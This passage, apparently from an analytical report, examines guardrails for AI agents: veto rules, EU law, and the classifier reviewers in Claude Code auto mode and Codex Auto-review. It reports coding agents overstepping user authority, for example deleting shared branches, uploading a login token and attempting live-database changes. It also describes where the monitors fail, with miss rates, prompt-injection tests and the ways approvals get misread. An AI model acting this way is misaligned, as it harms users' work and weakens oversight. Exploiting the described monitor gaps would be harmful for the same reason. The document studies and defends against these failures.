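A simpler combination applies the fixed conditions first, then uses a score to choose among the remaining options. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) gives an example with three invented services that could summarise a confidential case. The service with the best fit and highest predicted confidence is in the eastern United States, but the request allows only the western region, so the system removes it before ranking the other two. If no service meets the conditions, the system can ask for clarification or for approval of an exception, but it may not silently turn the rule into a score penalty. This is also a proposal without test results.

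*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) applies a similar mixture to wireless networks. Its risk score combines the type of action (weighted 0.3), how out of date the agent's information is (0.3), conflicts with other actions (0.2) and demand for the same equipment (0.2). The paper describes these weights as hand-assigned defaults. An action must also meet a separate feasibility requirement.

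In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, Sarker (2026) simulated a rule that automates a decision only if the confidence score and the source's authority each pass a threshold. Authority, which also raises the confidence score, means the source's standing, such as that of a statute compared with a commentary, not the agent's permission to act. In 200 runs of 10,000 invented decisions, this rule and a rule based only on the model's confidence each automated about 44% of cases. The rule that included authority was wrong in 8.8% of its automated decisions, compared with 12.3% for the other.

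That result is unsurprising because Sarker's equations made errors more likely when a source had little authority, and the mixed rule used the exact authority values while the other rule didn't use authority at all. Sarker also didn't test a combined score without the separate threshold. The result therefore shows that relevant information helps, but not that a veto works better than a score based on the same information.

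### When the conditions are estimates

The main objection to a boundary is that someone has to check whether each condition is met. This is easy for a spending limit. But whether a suspension is proportionate, or whether a user's vague message gave permission, is a judgment that a model or a person has to make and will sometimes get wrong.

Suppose an action meets four conditions and the system recognises each of them 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of recognising all four is

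0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81,

so the system stops about 19% of legitimate actions. With ten conditions, it would stop about 40%. To stop only 5% with four conditions, it would have to recognise each one about 98.7% of the time. If the errors always occurred together, the four-condition system would stop just 5%, but they would have to overlap a good deal before the problem became small.

The same strictness does catch most illegitimate actions. Suppose an action fails one of the four conditions, and the system wrongly passes a failed condition 5% of the time. The action gets through only if the system makes that mistake and recognises that the other three conditions are met, which happens about 4.3% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 proposed actions were illegitimate, the system would let about 2 of them through. It would also stop about 176 of the 950 legitimate actions, so nearly four in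 five of the actions it stopped would be legitimate.

The contrast between boundaries and scores is less sharp when a model estimates the chance that the user gave permission. Someone has to choose the probability that counts as a yes, and this choice involves the same balance of errors as any other threshold. A veto then consists of several thresholds instead of one. It still has the advantage that strong evidence about one condition can't make up for weak evidence about another.

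However, separate thresholds can hide some risk. An action could pass four thresholds of 0.95 even if the chance that all four conditions hold is as low as 0.80. Armesto and Kolb's formula avoids this by applying its threshold to the combined probability. To calculate that probability, though, a developer would need to know how the conditions depend on each other.

A company can often record permission in advance so that a system doesn't have to estimate it. The shop could store Omar's approval in its database with the order number, the amount and an expiry date, and the payment system could look it up. Authority is therefore one of the easier conditions to check if someone has recorded it. Coding agents often have to infer it from what the user typed, and researchers have begun to measure how often such checks go wrong.

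Some conditions will remain uncertain, so Zabolotnii lets a check return "unknown" as well as pass or fail, and an unknown stops the action just as a failure does. This avoids guessing but causes more delays and more work for reviewers. Zabolotnii acknowledges that stopping when in doubt can itself do harm, for example by delaying medical care.

### What European law requires

Some laws already make permission a separate requirement from accuracy. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is one such decision.

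There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law that includes safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender whose model is right 99.9% of the time still needs one of these three grounds, because high accuracy is not an exception. The same could apply to Lavi's platform if the account holder earned a living through it.

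The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for reliability and human control, and providers of high-risk AI systems must meet both. The high-risk class includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, but the article sets no minimum percentage. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

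Article 14 contains both graded and fixed requirements. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, a requirement that resembles Armesto and Kolb's rising threshold. But when a high-risk system identifies a person remotely from their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This condition applies even if the match score is 99.99%. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

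Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the two AI Act articles don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. The shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group.

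None of these articles sets a confidence score above which a machine may decide alone. Applying their conditions also takes judgement, beginning with whether a decision was "solely" automated. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

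## How do coding agents check that a user authorised an action?

A coding agent often has to infer what it is allowed to do from a user's sentence, whereas the shop can store a refund limit in a database. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Suppose the shop's programmer, Priya, asks one to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the code. Some branches exist only on her laptop, and others are on a server she shares with colleagues. If the agent deletes old branches from the server, it may identify every branch correctly and still do more than she meant.

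Anthropic describes similar incidents in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a design post from March 2026. Agents inside the company deleted branches from a server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. The company calls these actions overeager, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

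### How far did the agent go?

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scores overstepping and harm separately, because a coding agent can overstep without doing much damage. A judge model first estimates the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. One score measures how far the agent went beyond that mandate, and the other measures how serious and how reversible the unauthorised actions were. An agent that deleted an unwanted backup the user hadn't mentioned could score high for overstepping and low for harm. Neither score penalises needless questions or refusals, so an agent that asked about everything would do very well on this test.

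Coding agents overstep less when the prompt states what the user has authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same harmless tasks with and without such a statement. Claude Code took overeager actions in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model they compared across products. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Agents that work with few interruptions overstepped much more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

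Qu and colleagues conclude that agents match their actions to the wording of the statement instead of inferring limits from the task. A sentence about scope seems to work, which could be good news for users, but Priya's four-word request doesn't include one. A test that always includes such a sentence would miss the problem.

Fixed controls can't enforce most of what users want to forbid. Programmers often write standing instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in these files with the product's built-in controls and found that, by the strict standard, the controls could enforce only 4.4% of the rules. A control can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that rule depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns can't match on. Enforcing the other rules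 requires reading each action and judging whether it complies.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask the user before most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. They could also switch the checks off. Auto mode, which Anthropic released as a research preview in March 2026, has a classifier judge the risky actions instead.

Most actions never reach the classifier. In the March design, Claude Code sorted them into three tiers:

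- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can review and reverse them with version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

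Auto mode suspends permission rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Otherwise, a rule that a user once added for convenience could let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier checking them.

The classifier is a two-stage cascade, like the ones that check for weapons questions. First, a fast filter gives a one-token answer, block or allow, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it answers "block", the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

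The classifier's instructions treat whatever the user asked for as authorised, and whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The question "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise the agent to make the fix. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the agent chose the target and the job might belong to someone else.

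The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't get an action approved by claiming, for example, that "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

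Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because the requests were no longer in its input. The chosen version leaves out the agent's messages and the tool results, so if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

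An agent can delegate part of its work to a second agent, which receives its instructions as if a user had written them, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with what the user said.

### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. Under the March rules, a session with no user present ended at that point. Under the later rules in Anthropic's documentation, the agent keeps working in such a session, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

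Letting the agent continue makes false alarms much less costly. If the false-alarm rate is 0.4% and a long session includes 500 harmless actions that the classifier checks, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 0.87,

assuming independent errors. Ending the session at every block would therefore ruin most long sessions. As it is, the agent loses a step and usually finds another route. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 checked actions for false alarms alone to reach the limit of 20.

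### What the reasoning stage costs

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| | False alarms on real actions | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

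The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the false alarms from the fast filter, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter caught.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common overeager actions are. If they make up 1 in 1,000 of the actions the classifier checks, then over 10,000 actions the reasoning stage would prevent about 809 wrong blocks and let through about one more overeager action. By the cost formula, the stage is worth having unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. A wrong block leads to one retry, so deleting a colleague's work could plausibly exceed that ratio, but deleting a scratch file would not.

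The 17% is also imprecise, since it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might be easier or harder for a classifier to catch.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number". It says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action.

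### When an approval covers less than it seems to

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. For example, a user tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging). The agent attempts a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of a branch and can erase other people's work. The classifier identifies the danger but accepts the instruction as consent, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

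An earlier approval can mislead the classifier in the same way. If Priya approved a force-push to her own test branch this morning, that doesn't authorise one this afternoon to a branch she shares with colleagues. Authorisation has to cover the action, its target and its extent. Priya's approval covered force-pushing but not to the shared branch, and "Clean up the PR" names a target without specifying what to do to it. In both cases, the classifier accepts apparent consent without checking all three.

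The classifier has already detected the danger when it makes this error, so better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Interpreting consent more strictly would presumably block more actions that users had requested, as the version without user messages did.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, users need to be specific when they authorise an action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs new approval unless the user has clearly given standing permission.

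Users can also withdraw permission. If Priya writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block any deployment until she lifts the restriction herself, even if the agent thinks she has finished her review. The restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings, which applies before the classifier runs.

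A model still has to apply these rules of interpretation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left the target, how much damage was possible or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions, according to *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a report by the technology outlet Machine Heart. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files. Auto mode allows these edits without consulting the classifier, so every unsafe one counted as a miss.

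The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and their figure includes actions that the classifier never judged. Their result suggests that auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on how precisely users word their requests, which a single average can't show.

### Later changes

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. Its evidence included a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic updated in October, describes several changes to the classifier.

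Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now a hard denial, which means the classifier should never approve it, even if the user asks. To do it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denials. These are what the debate over legitimacy calls veto conditions, while a force-push is still a softer prohibition that specific consent can override.

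The software also gives the classifier more facts. Before the agent sends code to a repository (a shared store for a project's files), the software checks whether the repository is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the software checks whether there are any. If there are none, discarding them is harmless, so these facts can settle some cases without the classifier having to interpret what Priya said.

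Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after the changes by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, some of which Apollo had shared with Anthropic and some of which it had withheld. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on the withheld attacks was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks.

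The 7% does not update the 17%. Apollo's attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, while the 17% came from actions real agents took while trying to be helpful. Anthropic's August post gives no new miss rate for the 52 overeager actions.

Some defaults became looser. In March, the block rules covered pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. According to the later documentation, these pushes are allowed by default, although the classifier still checks the content for secrets and blocks force-pushes. A company that wants a person to approve every push has to add a rule. The classifier may be as accurate as before, but the policy now counts these pushes as authorised even if the user didn't request them.

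### No successes in 720 attempts

The same post reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, found that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all the runs were independent and about 4.2% if the ten runs of a scenario always had the same result. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody was adjusting them to get past auto mode.

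The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode itself contributes. With all permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average. That would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, wrote on his blog that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

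### Codex puts the sandbox first

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent can work inside the sandbox without asking, but it must request approval to do anything outside it, such as contacting a website or editing a file elsewhere on the computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature released in April 2026, describes how a second agent can answer those requests in place of the user. Turning the feature on changes only who reviews the requests, so the sandbox's limits stay the same.

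The reviewing agent reads the user's messages and the main agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results. It can also do its own read-only lookups, though it rarely does. OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what to show the reviewer, although neither company's reviewer reads the main agent's private reasoning. Auto-review could see where job abc123 came from, but it also reads text that an attacker might have written and explanations that the main agent might have slanted.

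*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Codex's reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. After a denial, the main agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then reassesses the request, taking the approval into account, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Because the approval covers a single recorded action, the reviewer doesn't have to infer how far it extends. Auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes when inferring how far an approval extended.

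*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With the reviewer, the user therefore received three requests for approval instead of 720.

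OpenAI used mostly synthetic cases to measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands and that it doesn't guarantee security.

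### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared

It is tempting to put the companies' results side by side.

| | Auto mode (March 2026) | Auto-review (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Actions that rules and file-edit permissions don't already allow | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Ordinary actions stopped | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests, or 0.07% of all actions |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

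Auto-review appears more than twice as obstructive as auto mode per request reviewed, but only a little over one-sixth as obstructive per agent action. Neither comparison is fair, because the sandbox lets most harmless actions through without sending them to Auto-review. OpenAI also measured Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved, and users who clicked without reading may have approved some requests that Auto-review was right to stop.

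The figures for overeager actions have different problems. Anthropic's 52 cases happened in real sessions, while OpenAI created synthetic cases to cover dangers that rarely appear in its traffic. A synthetic case may be more obvious than a real one, in which the agent's action usually looks like sensible problem-solving. The difference between 83% and 90% is also well within the uncertainty of a test with 52 cases. Each company tested its own product and used its own definition of what the reviewer should stop.

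The Trajectory Labs study ran both products on the same attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Codex did worse than Claude Code in this test, but switching from full access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, a much larger measured effect than auto mode had in Claude Code. Anthropic paid for the study and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The test used instructions from attackers, so it doesn't show which product is better at interpreting a user's request such as "Clean up the PR".

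### What will the command actually do?

A reviewer can correctly understand what the user permitted and still approve an unauthorised action if it doesn't know what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files. The agent proposes the usual command, "make clean", which runs instructions from a project file. In one project those instructions delete only the temporary files, but in another they also delete the source code. The request and the command are the same in both projects, so a reviewer that reads only those can't tell the two cases apart.

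Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could easily lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 further tasks, in which a project's tool did damage that wasn't apparent from its command, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. These figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because auto mode's classifier ran on a small OpenAI model instead of Claude and the runs without approval used different surrounding software. They didn't test Codex's Auto-review because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the workspace, where Codex's default settings don't call the reviewer.

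A system called Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace before its changes become final. It then gives a reviewer a short report of what changed, which secrets the command read and which outside connections it tried to make. If the reviewer decides these effects go beyond the user's request, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, with the same models, reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the larger set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with misleading tools. Caution alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Caper's reviewer also blocked fewer harmless actions when it had the report. Each task with a misleading tool had a harmless version with the same request and command, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of these versions without the report and 1.0% with it. The report added about 0.2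 cents to the cost of a task.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its copy, so it cuts off the network while it tries a command. A force-push has to reach a shared server, so it can't finish during the trial. Caper could record the attempted connection, but its reviewer would still have to decide whether "Clean up the PR" authorised the force-push.

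## Do people catch the errors that are passed to them?

Many guardrails refer uncertain cases to a person, which helps only if the person notices errors. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people do, to support its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier reviews commands instead of the user.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

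Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study in which they approved or rejected a coding agent's commands as it worked in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

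According to the published counts, the testers rejected the dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second layer behind the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it let through, about 5%, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11%.

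The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared, so part of the drop could come from differences between people who had long sessions and those who had short ones.

### What is a weak reviewer worth?

In the cost formula for a threshold, suppose a review catches only a share d of wrong decisions and leaves the right ones alone. It then saves d × (1 − p) × c_e on average, so the agent should act alone when

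p ≥ 1 − c_r/(d × c_e).

For Dana's kettle, a manager who catches 13.6% of errors would lower the shop's threshold from 0.95 to about 0.63. A manager who catches only 5% would lower it to zero, because reviewing a decision that is certainly wrong would save 5% of 40 dollars on average, which is the 2 dollars the review costs. For Omar's 400-dollar coffee machine, the manager who catches 5% would be worth asking whenever the agent is less than 90% sure.

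Omar's refund would still need her permission, however carelessly she reads.

### How far does the experiment carry?

With 1,053 testers, sampling error is small (the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%). But programmers may not behave like this in their own code, because the testers had nothing to lose. Priya, by contrast, would recognise the names of her colleagues' branches and would have to explain to them what had happened to their work.

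Other features of the study probably helped the testers do better than people would at work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the swapped-in command was clearly dangerous, which real overeager actions often aren't. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The study also doesn't report false alarms for either side, so its comparison is incomplete. Including them probably wouldn't change which side did better, since the classifier stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's March test. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

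The study did not test how well people review a single rare, important decision when they have time to think. Its results are therefore no reason to drop Anthropic's current advice that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

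These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. There would then be about 6 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and about 7 with auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so either mode could have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The result is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

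### Why do people reject plans but not commands?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. The 39% shows that people will say no when a question engages them, but it doesn't measure how well they catch danger, because a user may turn down a safe plan that isn't what she had in mind.

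The user usually sees a plan before the work starts. It is written in ordinary language, and she can check it against what she wants, which she knows better than anyone. Permission prompts interrupt her dozens or hundreds of times, and she often can't tell from the text what a shell command will do. If Priya had seen a plan that said "delete every branch older than six months, including those on the shared server", she would probably have objected, but she might well approve the command that does it. Review seems to work better when it is rare and the reviewer knows things the machine doesn't, although we can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether these are the reasons or whether plans simply give people more to disagree with.

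Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without a classifier, those sessions would have no review at all.

### When the machine has already answered

Someone who approves an agent's action sees the machine's answer before forming her own. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept such answers and disregard evidence against them. Researchers first described it in aviation, and much of the recent work comes from medicine.

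*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when it was right. The suggestions were simulated, so the rates don't describe any real product.

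Training doesn't seem to remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT gave answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose ChatGPT gave answers without them. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to routine approval, in which physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients. The physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

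*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. It also reports that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason, but a human reviewer usually reads them.

Some evidence suggests that people do catch errors. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition software in healthcare, reports that clinicians' editing reduced clinically significant errors in draft notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those clinicians presumably remembered the appointment and could check the draft against their memory. They found omissions harder to spot, and in one simulation editing a note took 4.5 minutes on average. At that pace, a person would need 54 hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's Auto-review example.

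*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. Software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who didn't. However, the trial didn't plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

Warnings about particular cases may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 trial, 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both cues, the trial can't separate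 their effects. The traffic light could also mislead doctors if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, because it would then be green for a wrong answer.

### What alarms do to the people who answer them

Hospital software warns doctors about drug allergies, doses and interactions, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% and explains that false alarms can make dismissal a habit, so doctors also overlook important alerts. This effect, known as alert fatigue, makes prevalence more important than the cost formulas suggest, because a reviewer whose alarms are right only 2.3% of the time may stop looking for the real ones. The evidence that the number of alerts itself causes the decline is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and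 physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who got fewer than 10, but the study relied partly on self-reports.

What the software requires people to do after an alert seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a Shanghai hospital's software flagged in 2024.

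| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reminder) | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Revise it or write a reason (warning) | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise it (mandatory) | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital didn't assign the three levels at random, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the extra demand. A stopped prescription also isn't necessarily a caught error. Doctors dropped 68% of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis, and some of the diagnosis flags may have been false alarms.

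The hospital also had a second human check. If a pharmacist was online, she reviewed the doctor's written reason, but if she didn't respond within 30 seconds, the prescription counted as approved. Pharmacists ran out of time on 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions that reached them, or 21%. When they objected, the doctor could overrule them by writing another reason. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead advises that an action shouldn't go ahead if the review times out.

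### Choosing what to send

If reviewers' attention is scarce, a company should direct it to the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to find those cases in content moderation. A language model first decides whether a post breaks a rule, or answers that the evidence or the rule is inconclusive. The system records the probability of the chosen answer, the gap between that probability and the next highest, the confidence the model states, and whether it called the case inconclusive. The second model, a simple linear one, learns from labelled examples to use these signals to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a person reviews the post.

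The two inconclusive answers can also determine who handles the case next. A post with missing context can go to a senior reviewer, and one that falls under an unclear rule can go to whoever writes the policy.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini on about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong, the best single signal sent 331 to review and the second model sent 148. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38. However, their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then also subtracts it. Their accuracy scores imply how many errors each method caught, so one can recalculate the total using their assumption that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error.

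| | Items reviewed | Errors caught (of 150) | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Best single signal | 331 | 117 | 245 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 140 |

The second model is still 43% cheaper than the single signal, but only 7% cheaper than having no review. It catches slightly fewer errors than the single signal, and its saving comes from triggering fewer than half as many reviews.

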